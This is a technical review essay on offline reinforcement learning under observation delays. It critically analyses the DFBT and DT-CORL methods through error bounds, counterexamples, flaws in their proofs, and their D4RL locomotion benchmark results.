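The obvious way to predict several steps ahead is to learn a model of one step and apply it $\Delta$ times, each time to its own previous output. Errors then build up. Suppose each prediction adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and the true dynamics stretch the distance between two states by at most a factor $L$ per step. After two steps, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ from the second prediction plus $L\varepsilon$ inherited from the first. After $\Delta$ steps, it is at most

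$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{\Delta-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^\Delta - 1}{L - 1}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limits are:

| Stretch per step | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L = 0.9$ | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| $L = 1$ | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| $L = 1.2$ | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.87 |

Wu, Wang and colleagues describe this growth as exponential in the delay, but it is exponential only when $L$ is above 1. The smoothness condition that Zhan and colleagues use to guarantee a finite $L_Q$ requires $L$ to be below about 1.01 at $\gamma = 0.99$, which keeps the 16-step error below about 0.17. A system whose prediction error grows rapidly therefore does not meet this condition.

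The formula also gives a worst-case bound. With $L = 1.2$ and a delay of 128 steps, it allows an error of 680 million, even though a real robot's joints have a limited range of motion.

Wu, Wang and colleagues avoid the recursion with their Directly Forecasting Belief Transformer (DFBT). A transformer is a network that processes a whole sequence and learns which parts matter for each output. DFBT receives a sequence of $\Delta$ entries, each containing the stale observation, one pending action and the reward for that action. It predicts all $\Delta$ missing states, from $s_{t-\Delta+1}$ to $s_t$, at once. DFBT does not use one predicted state as input for predicting another, so an early mistake does not automatically carry over to later states.

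A direct model has to learn a harder function than a one-step model. In Hopper, a one-step model has 14 input numbers at any delay, while a direct model has 59 at a delay of 16 steps, even if rewards are excluded. A one-step model can also chain familiar transitions into a sequence that never occurred in the log, whereas a direct model has to generalise from whole action sequences.

### DFBT's guarantee and its accuracy

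The theory behind DFBT bounds the extra loss caused by an imperfect predictor. If its error is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{direct}}$ for every augmented state and every one of the $\Delta$ predictions, the extra loss is at most

$$L_V\,\varepsilon_{\text{direct}}, \qquad L_V = L_Q(1 + L_\pi)$$

The bound for step-by-step prediction has the recursive error in place of $\varepsilon_{\text{direct}}$. Direct forecasting therefore has the better guarantee if

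$$\varepsilon_{\text{direct}} \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^\Delta-1}{L-1}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.2$, a direct model may be wrong by 0.05 at 4 steps and by 0.87 at 16.

The delay does not appear in the direct bound only because $\varepsilon_{\text{direct}}$ already includes any effect of a longer delay on the network's accuracy. The theory does not establish how much data a network needs to reach a given $\varepsilon_{\text{direct}}$, and Wu, Wang and colleagues leave that question to future work. The result also compares two upper bounds, so the actual loss could be smaller with step-by-step prediction even when the condition holds.

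The case for direct forecasting therefore rests on experiments. Wu, Wang and colleagues trained DFBT and three earlier predictors on a mixture of random, medium and expert D4RL data for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. The earlier predictors were DATS, which predicts each next state as a Gaussian distribution; D-Dreamer, which uses a recurrent network; and D-SAC, which uses a transformer. In their plots of error for delays of 2 to 128 steps, DFBT was the most accurate as delays grew, and they describe its error as largely unaffected by delay length.

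They then froze each predictor and used its output to train a policy online under delay. The table compares DATS and DFBT with BPQL, an online method that gives the policy the augmented state instead of a prediction. Scores are averages over five runs, scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and SAC without delay gets 1.

| Robot | Delay in steps | DATS, step by step | DFBT, direct | BPQL, no predictor |
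|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| HalfCheetah | 32 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| HalfCheetah | 128 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Hopper | 8 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Hopper | 32 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Hopper | 128 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Walker2d | 8 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Walker2d | 32 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| Walker2d | 128 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.07 |

DFBT beats DATS in every comparison, but it clearly beats BPQL only at long delays. At a delay of 8 steps, BPQL scores slightly higher than DFBT on all three robots, so a predictor isn't necessary for short delays if the learner can train online.

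Earlier predictors' recursion may not be the only reason DFBT outperforms them. D-SAC's computing time does not grow with the delay, which suggests that it also predicts in a single pass, although the paper groups it with step-by-step methods. Yet D-SAC scored only 0.16 on Hopper with an 8-step delay. The critic for DFBT's policy also learns from rewards over eight steps at once, which could have helped, but a version with one-step targets still scored 0.92 on the same task.

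Hopper's scores also show that an accurate predictor isn't enough at very long delays. DFBT's score falls from 0.89 at a delay of 16 steps to 0.19 at 64, even though its prediction error supposedly hardly changes. A likely reason is that at a delay of 64 steps, Hopper has to move for half a second before its first observation arrives, and it can fall in that time. HalfCheetah cannot fall, and its score stays at about 0.4 from 16 steps to 128.

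Wu, Wang and colleagues also tested noisy versions of the three tasks at a delay of 128 steps, with a noise probability of 0.001. DFBT scored 0.35 on HalfCheetah, 0.13 on Hopper and 0.30 on Walker2d, somewhat below its noise-free results. If the noise occurs independently at each step, about 88% of the 128-step windows contain none, so these scores are weak evidence of how DFBT would perform on machines with constant disturbances.

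### Which network predicts best on Hopper?

DT-CORL uses the same kind of transformer as DFBT. To justify that choice, Zhan and colleagues trained three predictors on the medium Hopper log and tested them in the simulator, up to 16 steps ahead. The predictors were the transformer, an ensemble of simple feed-forward networks, and a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into a prediction, here over 20 rounds.

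The ensemble's error grew rapidly with the number of steps. The diffusion model and the transformer both stayed accurate over many steps, but the diffusion model took about 30 times as long. The last two columns convert the computing times into control steps, assuming each network takes as long on HalfCheetah as on Hopper.

| Predictor | Parameters (millions) | Computing time | In Hopper steps | In HalfCheetah steps |
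|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.87 | 22 ms | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Ensemble | 1.80 | 70 ms | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| Diffusion model | 3.96 | 665 ms | 83 | 13 |

Zhan and colleagues also varied the size of the transformer at a delay of 16 steps. Width is the number of values the network uses to represent each entry in the sequence. The fourth column gives the number of passes through the log needed to reach an error of 0.01, averaged over three training runs.

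| Width | Layers | Parameters (millions) | Passes to reach 0.01 | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 10 | 7.87 | 14.3 | 0.32 |
| 256 | 8 | 7.08 | 18.0 | 0.63 |
| 256 | 6 | 6.28 | 29.0 | 0.95 |
| 256 | 4 | 5.49 | not reached | 1.24 |
| 128 | 10 | 4.64 | 61.3 | 1.44 |
| 64 | 10 | 3.82 | not reached | 2.68 |

Removing two of the ten layers cuts the parameters by only 10% but doubles the error. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the largest version strikes the best balance and that bigger models would bring diminishing returns. But they tested nothing bigger, and the error was still falling quickly at the top of the range, so a larger transformer might well predict better.

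The prediction error is a mean squared error over all 11 numbers in Hopper's state, which include heights, angles and velocities, so it does not show which of them the network gets wrong. An error of 0.2 radians in the torso's tilt is the difference between standing upright and falling, while an error of the same size in a joint's velocity may not matter.

### The predictor adds its own delay

The transformer takes 22 ms, or nearly three 8 ms Hopper steps, to estimate the robot's current state. On that hardware, a sensor lag of 4 steps would become a total delay of 7, so the network would have to predict 7 steps ahead. It also couldn't produce a new estimate every step unless several computations overlapped. Its computing time had a standard deviation of 9 ms, so even with a constant sensor lag, the total delay would be random.

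The DT-CORL evaluation does not appear to count computing time as delay. Zhan and colleagues measure delay in control steps, and their deployed controller receives an observation, predicts the state and chooses an action all within one step. They don't mention adding computing time to $\Delta$, and a typical simulator pauses while the policy computes. The Hopper scores therefore seem to show how DT-CORL performs when its transformer takes no time to run.

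When a predictor's computing time grows with the number of steps it predicts, each added step also adds to the delay it must compensate for. The ensemble takes about 4.3 ms, or 0.54 Hopper steps, to predict each step. To compensate for a sensor lag of 4 steps plus its own computing time, it would have to predict about 9 steps ahead, because $n = 4 + 0.54n$ gives $n \approx 8.7$. The diffusion model would have to predict more than 80 steps ahead.

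Faster code or hardware might solve much of this. Wu, Wang and colleagues measured 4.2 ms for DFBT on HalfCheetah at delays of 8, 32 and 128 steps, with the same width and number of layers as the 22 ms transformer. DATS, which predicts step by step, took 1.1 ms at 8 steps, 3.9 ms at 32 and 15 ms at 128, so it was faster than DFBT until the delay reached roughly 35 steps. A 4.2 ms computation fits into one Hopper step, but if latency is rounded up, it would still add one step to a delay that is otherwise a whole number of steps.

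### Low error on the log, high error in use

A predictor, like a relabelled policy, can be perfectly accurate on the log and still fail when a different policy controls the machine. In the integrator's log, the present position always equals −0.25 times the last action, so a network could learn to predict the position from that action alone, without using the stale observation.

Suppose offline training produces a gentler policy with a gain of 0.5, and the first estimate, at position 1, is correct. The policy issues −0.5 and the position becomes 0.5, but the shortcut gives an estimate of 0.125. The next action is therefore −0.0625 instead of the correct −0.25. Later actions shrink further, and the system comes to rest at about 0.43 while the estimate approaches zero. The correct formula, the old state plus the pending actions, would have worked with any policy.

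A one-step model has the same problem here, since the rule "the next state is a fifth of this one" also fits every row. Variation in the logged actions helps both kinds of model, but a direct model needs more of it. For the cart, a one-step model needs data on three actions at each position. At a delay of 16 steps, there are about 43 million possible action sequences for each position, and a direct model has to generalise to nearly all of them.

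The DFBT accuracy results come from a favourable test. Wu, Wang and colleagues measured the errors on D4RL data, where the behaviour policies chose the actions, and their training mixture included random behaviour, in which actions do not depend on the state. A predictor trained only on an expert log has no such variation to learn from. Zhan and colleagues tested their Hopper predictors in the simulator, which is closer to real use. The four transformers that reached an error of 0.01 on the log had prediction errors between 0.32 and 1.44 in the simulator. The two measures may use different scales, and training continued after the models reached 0.01, but a good fit to the log did not determine how well they predicted in the simulator.

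Prediction errors can also compound during deployment. A wrong estimate leads to an action that the policy would not have chosen in the true state. That action stays in the predictor's input for the next $\Delta$ steps, making the history less like those in the log. Zhan and colleagues give this as a reason a belief model and a policy trained separately can collapse together. In their Hopper experiments, a separately trained belief model led to lower returns.

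The true state arrives $\Delta$ steps later, so a deployed controller can measure its prediction errors and learn from them, but an offline learner has to manage without this correction. Wu, Wang and colleagues tested such learning online at a delay of 32 steps. Continuing to train DFBT while the policy learned raised the score from 0.68 to 0.84 on Hopper and from 0.64 to 0.96 on Walker2d, but HalfCheetah's score went from 0.42 to 0.39. The gains are consistent with the log lacking the policy's own action histories, although the extra data alone could also have helped, and the Walker2d result varied widely between runs. Starting with a predictor trained on the log was still much better than training one online from scratch, which scored only about 0.1 on all three robots.

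## How can a policy be trained through predicted states?

A policy trained only on true states is not exposed to a belief model's errors during training. DT-CORL, by Zhan and colleagues, therefore trains the policy on states predicted by the belief model, with a penalty that keeps its actions close to the logged ones.

### The objective over augmented states

The method starts from relabelled data. Each example has an augmented state $x$, the logged action $a$ and the next augmented state $x'$. An ordinary critic for the delayed problem would minimise the average over the log of

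$$\Big(Q_\Delta(x,a) - r_\Delta(x,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_\Delta(\cdot\mid x')}\big[Q_\Delta(x',a')\big]\Big)^2$$

Here $\pi_\Delta$ is a policy that acts on augmented states, $Q_\Delta$ estimates its Q-values, and $r_\Delta$ is the expected reward under the belief. The policy then maximises $Q_\Delta$, subject to the limit

$$D(\pi_\Delta,\mu_\Delta) \le \epsilon$$

where $\mu_\Delta$ is the distribution of logged actions that follow a given augmented state, $D$ measures how far two policies differ, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed.

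A hard limit is difficult to enforce on a neural network, so Zhan and colleagues use a penalty instead, as the earlier offline method BRAC does. They subtract the penalty from both the policy's objective and the critic's target, so the critic assigns lower values to a policy that departs from the logged data.

### From augmented states to predicted ones

DT-CORL replaces the augmented state with a predicted state $\hat s$, so the networks' input no longer grows with the delay. The critic minimises

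$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,a,x')\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\big[Q(\hat s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\big[r(\hat s,a)\big] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s',a'}\big[Q(\hat s',a')\big] + \lambda_1 W_1(\pi,\mu_\Delta)\Big)^2\Big]$$

and the policy, written here as a function with a single output, maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim\mathcal D,\ \hat s}\Big[Q\big(\hat s,\pi(\hat s)\big) - \lambda_2\big(\pi(\hat s)-a\big)^2\Big]$$

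The symbols have the following meanings:

- $\mathcal D$ is the relabelled log.
- $\hat s$ and $\hat s'$ are states drawn from the beliefs $b(\cdot\mid x)$ and $b(\cdot\mid x')$.
- $\pi$ is the policy, which now acts on ordinary states, and $a'$ is the action it chooses for $\hat s'$.
- $Q$ and $r$ are the Q-value and reward for ordinary states.
- $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance.
- $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

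The theory uses the Wasserstein distance, while the policy update uses the squared distance to the logged action. The squared penalty is much weaker for small deviations. Before weighting, a deviation of 0.1 is penalized by 0.01 instead of 0.1. The squared penalty also pulls the policy towards the average logged action. For example, if drivers in a log swerve left and right around an obstacle equally often, the average action is to drive straight into it.

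### One training update

Suppose a controller that varied its actions produced a log of the integrator $s(t+1)=s(t)+a(t)$. The positions are 10, 4, 5 and 2, the actions are −6, +1, −3 and −1, and the reward is minus the distance from zero. With a delay of two steps and made-up prediction errors, an update on the third row goes like this:

1. Relabelling gives $x=(10,-6,+1)$, $a=-3$, $r=-5$ and $x'=(4,+1,-3)$.
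2. The belief model predicts a present position of 5.2 and a next position of 2.1. The true values are 5 and 2.
3. The current policy, $\pi(s)=-0.8\,s$, chooses −1.68 for the predicted next position.
4. The critic values that choice at −2.62. Leaving out the critic's penalty, the target is $-5 + 0.99\times(-2.62) = -7.59$.
5. The critic moves its estimate for position 5.2 and action −3 towards −7.59.
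6. For position 5.2, the policy currently outputs −4.16. The value term pulls this towards −5.2, which would reach zero in one step, and the penalty pulls it towards the logged −3.

With an accurate critic and $\lambda_2=1$, the best compromise for this row is an action of −3.62. With $\lambda_2=0.2$, the value term dominates and the best action is −5.2. The penalty weight therefore has a large effect on the policy, but the paper's tables of settings don't give a value for either weight.

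Those tables do list batches of 256 rows, a critic update every training step, and a policy update every second step. On a server with an Nvidia A5000 graphics card, training takes about 2 hours for Hopper at a delay of 4 steps and about 7 hours for the Adroit pen task at a delay of 16 steps.

The logged reward is enough here because the system is deterministic. In random systems, the formula uses the reward of a predicted state, which may differ from the state that produced the logged reward, so the learner also needs a reward model.

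The number of steps in the critic's target is less clear. The earlier version of the paper, *Adapting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Delays*, describes multi-step targets, and its settings specify three steps. In their simplest form, such targets look like this:

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \gamma^3 Q\big(\hat s_{t+3},\pi(\hat s_{t+3})\big)$$

Multi-step targets carry information about a reward to earlier states in fewer updates. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* points out that predicting a whole sequence of states makes these targets easier to use. However, their intermediate actions come from the behaviour policy, so they partly measure the old behaviour. Retrace addresses this by giving later steps less weight when the current policy would be unlikely to choose the logged actions.

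The published version omits both the multi-step targets and the three-step setting. But the result tables that appear in both versions contain the same scores, so it is unclear which kind of target produced them.

### One step at deployment

The deployed controller keeps its last $\Delta$ actions in a buffer. Suppose the integrator's sensor delivers a position of 4, and the buffer holds +1 and −3. The belief model predicts 2.1, the policy outputs −1.68, and the controller sends that command. It then drops +1 from the buffer and appends −1.68. The deployed controller does not use the critic.

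During the first $\Delta$ steps, the controller has not yet issued enough actions to fill the buffer. Zhan and colleagues fill the buffer with random actions at the start, and they also insert a special marker wherever an action is missing so that the transformer ignores that position.

It is unclear how these fit together, since a buffer full of random actions has no missing entries. The random actions are a correct history if the machine carries them out, but otherwise the predictor adds movements that never happened. For example, if an integrator stays at 10 while its buffer holds +2 and +1, the predictor estimates 13. Markers avoid this error, provided the transformer was also trained with them.

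### Acting as if the guess were right

In the training example, the policy chose −1.68 for a position of 2.1, and the critic also evaluated that action at 2.1. The true position was 2, but the critic did not penalize the policy for the mismatch. In general, DT-CORL's objective samples a possible state from the belief, has the policy choose an action for it, and scores the action as if that state were the real one.

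This assumption introduces little error when predictions are nearly exact. With the fair coin, however, the objective gives a return of 10, because a policy that matches the sampled toss always appears to win. That policy can only guess the real toss, so its actual return is 5.

Planners for partially observed problems have long used an approximation called QMDP, which is less optimistic. It averages the undelayed Q-values over the belief for each action and then picks the action with the highest average. With $Q^*$ and $Q^*_\Delta$ as the best undelayed and delayed Q-values, the three ways of valuing an augmented state have a fixed order:

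$$\max_a Q^*_\Delta(x,a) \;\le\; \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\big[Q^*(\hat s,a)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\big[\max_a Q^*(\hat s,a)\big]$$

The left side is the exact value, QMDP is in the middle, and DT-CORL's objective, without penalties, leads to the right side. On the fair coin they give:

| Method | Choice | Promised return | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact delayed value | Safe action | 7 | 7 |
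| QMDP | Safe action | 9.7 | 7 |
| DT-CORL's objective | Match the sampled toss | 10 | 5 |

QMDP makes the right choice because it has to pick one action for both outcomes of the coin flip. It still overestimates the expected return, since it assumes that the controller will know the state from the next step on. It therefore assigns no value to keeping the future predictable, for example by slowing down before a bend.

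The return that DT-CORL's objective predicts also stays the same as the delay grows. With the sticky coin at a delay of 8 steps, the objective still predicts a return of 10, but a policy that acts on a sampled state gets 5.9, and one that acts on the more likely state gets 7.15.

Behaviour regularisation doesn't correct the choice in the fair-coin example. If the behaviour policy matched the toss 80% of the time and otherwise played safe, a policy that matches a sampled toss agrees with the logged action in 40% of the rows, while one that always plays safe agrees in 20%. Any penalty for departing from the logged actions therefore makes the safe action look even worse, provided all differences between actions count equally.

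The outcome on the coin also depends on the critic's implementation. The critic's loss compares averages over the belief, so a critic that assigns L a reward of 0.5 on both sides of the coin fits as well as one that assigns 1 and 0. The first would lead the policy to the safe action. If each update instead draws one predicted state and uses its reward, the critic learns 1 and 0, and the policy guesses.

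Two earlier methods that Zhan describes in the same talk as DT-CORL fall on different sides of this divide. The first is the method of Wu and colleagues that learns with the help of a shorter delay. According to the talk, its Q-values converge to

$$Q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{x_\tau\sim b(\cdot\mid x)}\big[Q^*_\tau(x_\tau,a)\big]$$

where $x_\tau$ is the augmented state for the shorter delay and $Q^*_\tau$ contains the best Q-values for that delay. If the shorter delay is zero, this is QMDP, and the method plays safe on the fair coin. The other, Variational Delayed Policy Optimization (VDPO), trains an undelayed policy and a delayed one that imitates it. The delayed policy converges to the average of the undelayed policy's choices over the belief, so it guesses. The talk also includes a proposition that the two methods converge to the same solution. This can be true in deterministic systems, but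 the coin is a counterexample in random ones.

### Bounds that become equalities

The derivation in the paper's appendix does not account for the loss in value from a wrong guess. It starts from the second bound from Wu and colleagues, which limits how far the delayed Q-value can fall below the average undelayed one. The appendix then replaces $Q_\Delta$ with that average minus the whole bound and labels the step an equivalence. But the bound is only the largest possible gap, and the actual gap may be much smaller. Inside the critic's squared error, this replacement can move the minimum in either direction.

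For the policy, the same ingredients give a valid lower bound. Let $\pi_\Delta$ be the policy that actually runs under delay, which draws a state from the belief and does what $\pi$ would do there. Its value $V_\Delta$ satisfies

$$V_\Delta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat s,\,a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)}\big[Q(\hat s,a)\big] - \frac{L_Q}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[W_1(\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s),\,\pi_\Delta(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

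with the last average taken over the augmented states that the delayed policy goes on to visit. The Wasserstein term measures how much the policy's actions differ between states that the controller cannot tell apart. It is zero for a policy that always plays safe, and 0.5 for one that matches the coin.

The appendix departs from this bound in two places. When it replaces the delayed policy's actions with those of $\pi$, it adds the largest possible difference in value, although a lower bound requires subtracting it. This changes the weight only slightly, from 100 times $L_Q$ to 98 times at $\gamma=0.99$. More seriously, the appendix merges the distance from $\pi$ to $\pi_\Delta$ and the distance from $\pi_\Delta$ to the log into a single distance from $\pi$ to the log. The triangle inequality guarantees only that the merged distance is no larger than the sum, so the new objective can exceed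 the return it was meant to bound. The merge also removes the delayed policy from the formula, including the term that measured the return lost by not knowing the state.

The fair-coin example, with a discount factor of 0.9 and the same log as before, shows the difference. The table uses $L_Q=1$ and the weight from the appendix, which is 8.1 here.

| Policy | Value without delay | Valid lower bound | Appendix's final objective | Actual return |
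|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the toss | 10 | 5 | 5.1 | 5 |
| Always play safe | 7 | 7 | 0.5 | 7 |

The valid bound equals the actual return for both policies, so it ranks them correctly. The appendix's objective reverses the order because it penalises the safe policy for choosing an action that is rare in the log.

In a deterministic system with perfect predictions, $\pi$ and $\pi_\Delta$ always choose the same action, so the missing term is zero. Zhan and colleagues' objective is then reasonable for offline learning, even though its derivation is flawed. With imperfect predictions, errors that the objective does not account for can reduce the policy's return.

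### Does each update improve the policy?

Zhan and colleagues also state that alternating the two updates raises the Q-values monotonically. Such claims rest on the classic policy improvement result. Its proof starts with the exact Q-values of the old policy and a new policy that scores at least as well on them in every state. Applying this inequality at one future step after another shows that the new policy's own Q-values are at least as high as the old policy's.

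The proof for DT-CORL starts from an inequality between the new policy's Q-values and the old policy's, which is essentially the conclusion to be proved. Maximising against the old critic would justify only an inequality with the old policy's Q-values on both sides.

The inequality also holds only on average over the log, so a policy could improve in nine common states and get worse in a tenth, which it might then visit more often. By contrast, Zhan states in a talk that the corresponding result for the shorter-delay method holds for every augmented state and action.

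The proof also establishes nothing about value alone, because the objective is value minus a penalty and can rise while value falls. For example, if a new policy lowers the value from 10 to 8 and the penalty from 5 to 1, the objective rises from 5 to 7.

A standard argument could probably repair part of the claim. If the critic were exact, the penalties consistent and the policy free to choose separately in each state, the penalized value would never fall. But that value is calculated as if the policy's guesses were always right. In the fair-coin example without penalties, switching from the safe action to matching the toss raises that value from 7 to 10 but lowers the actual return from 7 to 5.

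### Does the belief model keep learning?

According to the abstract in the conference proceedings, DT-CORL trains the belief jointly with the policy objective, which keeps value estimates and predictions aligned. The diagram in Zhan's talk shows a "Belief Pretrain" stage, then a "Belief PI" (policy iteration) stage, but the text below it describes "alternating (or joint)" updates of the belief model and the policy.

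The paper's settings suggest that the belief model, a transformer, is trained before the policy rather than alongside it. The transformer has its own table of settings, with 100 passes through the data and a separate optimiser. The table for policy training gives learning rates and update frequencies for the policy and the critic, but none for the belief model. The equations also suggest pretraining, since one minimises over $Q$ and the other maximises over $\pi$, while $b$ is fixed in both.

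If the belief model kept training on its prediction error, joint training would change little. Neither the logged data nor the prediction error depends on the current policy, so alternating the updates would amount to pretraining the belief model for longer, except that the policy would have to learn from a belief model that was still changing.

Joint training would make a difference if the policy's objective also changed the belief model, but this could be harmful because the model can raise $Q(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))$ by predicting states with high values. In the integrator, it could always predict a position of zero, where the reward is highest. Preventing this would require a strong prediction loss.

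### The case against training in two stages

A simpler alternative would be a two-stage pipeline that trains the belief model, trains an ordinary offline policy on true states, and joins them at deployment. Zhan and colleagues object that this biases the value targets, creates a mismatch between training and deployment, and provides fewer training signals.

The concern about value targets is sound in principle. A critic trained on true states estimates the value of a policy that always acts on the true state, so it overestimates what the policy will achieve with imperfect predictions. But DT-CORL's critic evaluates each action at the state for which the policy chose it, so it also doesn't account for the return lost when a prediction is wrong.

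The log contains the true next state $s'$, so a target in the style of the hindsight critics could account for the loss from acting on a wrong prediction by using $Q(s',\pi(\hat s'))$. On the fair coin, with predictions sampled independently of the real toss, this target would lead to the safe action if the critic correctly valued wrong guesses, which the log lacks. For deterministic systems, Zhan and colleagues allow logged transitions in the update except in terms that involve the policy. Their description permits this target but doesn't clearly specify it.

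DT-CORL's penalty exposes the policy to prediction errors by comparing $\pi(\hat s)$ with an action that the behaviour policy chose in the true state. If the predictions are noisy, the penalty is lower for a policy that reacts less strongly to them. But the predictions come from logged histories, on which the belief model makes smaller errors than it is likely to make at deployment.

The argument that errors accumulate when separately trained models are given unfamiliar histories applies to both DT-CORL and a two-stage pipeline. DT-CORL gets no corrective feedback from deployment either, since every training example comes from the same log. Its penalty may help, because a policy that stays near the logged actions also produces more familiar action histories. A two-stage pipeline could get the same benefit from TD3+BC, which has a similar penalty.

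The argument about training signals is the weakest. In a deterministic system, each logged row gives one predicted state, so both approaches have the same number of examples. In a random system, DT-CORL can draw several states for each row, but these samples contain only what the belief model has already learned from the log. The rewards could give the belief model an additional signal if their gradients reached it, but the equations do not include this.

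When the system is deterministic and the predictions are exact, $\hat s$ equals the logged state throughout training. DT-CORL then performs the same updates as an ordinary offline algorithm with the same penalties, and the two-stage pipeline produces the same policy. Any advantage of training through predicted states must therefore come from how the policy handles prediction errors. To measure this advantage, an experiment would have to use the same belief model, critic and penalty and change only whether the policy trains on true or predicted states. A comparison with Belief-CQL, the main two-stage baseline, doesn't isolate this change because Belief-CQL also uses a different offline algorithm, CQL.

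## How well does training through predicted states work?

With delays of up to 16 steps, DT-CORL loses little performance on Hopper and Walker2d but most of it on HalfCheetah. Zhan and colleagues trained it on D4RL logs and tested it only in the matching simulators. The delays were either fixed at 4, 8 or 16 steps or drawn uniformly from 1 up to one of those values. Each score is the average of three training runs.

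The main baselines, which Zhan and colleagues call Belief-CQL and Belief-IQL, are two-stage pipelines that join CQL or IQL to the same kind of transformer that DT-CORL uses. Zhan and colleagues report no scores without delay, so it is hard to tell from their tables how much any method loses to the delay. *CORL* (Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues, 2022), which describes the software library that Zhan and colleagues built on, provides a substitute. It lists delay-free D4RL scores for ten offline algorithms, averaged over four training runs. TD3+BC is the closest of these to DT-CORL, since both penalise the squared distance to the logged action.

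The table gives normalised returns at constant delays of 4, 8 and 16 steps, next to TD3+BC's delay-free score. The library has no scores for the expert logs.

| Robot | Log | TD3+BC, no delay | DT-CORL | Two-stage CQL | Two-stage IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Medium | 60.4 | 79.4 / 85.0 / 71.8 | 75.4 / 56.8 / 42.9 | 27.7 / 29.3 / 25.4 |
| Hopper | Medium-replay | 64.4 | 99.4 / 100.8 / 100.2 | 110.1 / 99.7 / 96.6 | 24.7 / 25.5 / 23.4 |
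| Hopper | Medium-expert | 101.2 | 113.0 / 112.2 / 109.9 | 92.9 / 39.5 / 35.2 | 26.7 / 26.6 / 24.7 |
| Hopper | Expert | – | 112.9 / 113.1 / 112.2 | 81.1 / 43.3 / 45.9 | 18.7 / 17.4 / 15.9 |
| Walker2d | Medium | 82.7 | 87.4 / 87.6 / 86.8 | 87.0 / 64.1 / 39.2 | 33.4 / 25.7 / 24.6 |
| Walker2d | Medium-replay | 85.6 | 93.6 / 90.5 / 88.1 | 93.3 / 93.5 / 61.0 | 28.2 / 20.6 / 18.3 |
| Walker2d | Medium-expert | 110.0 | 112.1 / 112.0 / 118.1 | 105.8 / 99.5 / 51.0 | 49.6 / 17.3 / 16.4 |
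| Walker2d | Expert | – | 110.9 / 111.2 / 110.5 | 111.1 / 110.8 / 97.7 | 25.5 / 19.9 / 16.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium | 48.1 | 47.4 / 27.8 / 6.4 | 49.2 / 8.9 / 3.0 | 30.8 / 10.6 / 5.3 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-replay | 44.8 | 43.6 / 27.1 / 7.9 | 36.1 / 14.4 / 6.4 | 23.3 / 13.8 / 9.7 |
| HalfCheetah | Medium-expert | 90.8 | 44.7 / 21.3 / 8.7 | 22.7 / 6.5 / 1.5 | 24.8 / 6.1 / 3.3 |
| HalfCheetah | Expert | – | 20.6 / 5.1 / 5.2 | 1.5 / 1.5 / 1.5 | 6.8 / 4.8 / 3.6 |

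Increasing the delay from 4 steps to 16 changes DT-CORL's score by less than 8 points on every Hopper and Walker2d log. Over the same range, two-stage CQL's average falls from 90 to 55 on Hopper and from 99 to 62 on Walker2d. At 16 steps, DT-CORL also beats the relabelled methods on all of these logs.

DT-CORL's results on the medium-replay logs are the best evidence that it does more than copy the logged behavior. Without delay, a policy cloned from these logs scores 29.8 on Hopper and 21.8 on Walker2d, while DT-CORL scores about 100 and 90 even with delay. On the expert logs, a good copy already scores near the top of the scale, so DT-CORL's scores of 110 to 113 don't show whether its critic helps.

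### Scores above the delay-free reference

DT-CORL beats delay-free TD3+BC on every Hopper and Walker2d log for which the table gives a reference score. Delay cannot help in principle, because a controller with fresh observations could always wait a few steps before using them, so the advantage must come from the learning algorithm or from how the researchers selected and scored the policies.

A better algorithm is a plausible explanation. DT-CORL's equations put the penalty in both the policy's objective and the critic's target, as does ReBRAC, a later refinement of TD3+BC. Tarasov and colleagues report that ReBRAC scores 102.3 on Hopper's medium dataset without delay. Against that score, DT-CORL's 79.4 with a 4-step delay would be a substantial loss.

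The other possibility is the choice of checkpoint. The CORL repository lists scores for both the last and the best policy in each training run, with a warning that it isn't always clear which of the two a paper reports. TD3+BC's best checkpoints score 70.4, 98.1 and 113.2 on Hopper's medium, medium-replay and medium-expert logs, and 86.9, 91.2 and 112.2 on Walker2d's. DT-CORL's scores at a 4-step delay are within 2.5 points of these on five of the six logs. Zhan and colleagues describe their scores only as averages over training runs, so the match could be a coincidence. The choice of checkpoint matters in practice because finding the best one requires testing each candidate in the simulator, which an offline learner cannot do. On Hopper's medium-replay log, using the best checkpoint instead of the last raises TD3+BC's score by 34 points.

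### Where a baseline wins

The locomotion results include 72 comparisons of the three methods across constant and random delays. DT-CORL scores highest in 58, two-stage CQL in 13, and two-stage IQL in one (HalfCheetah's medium-replay log at 16 steps).

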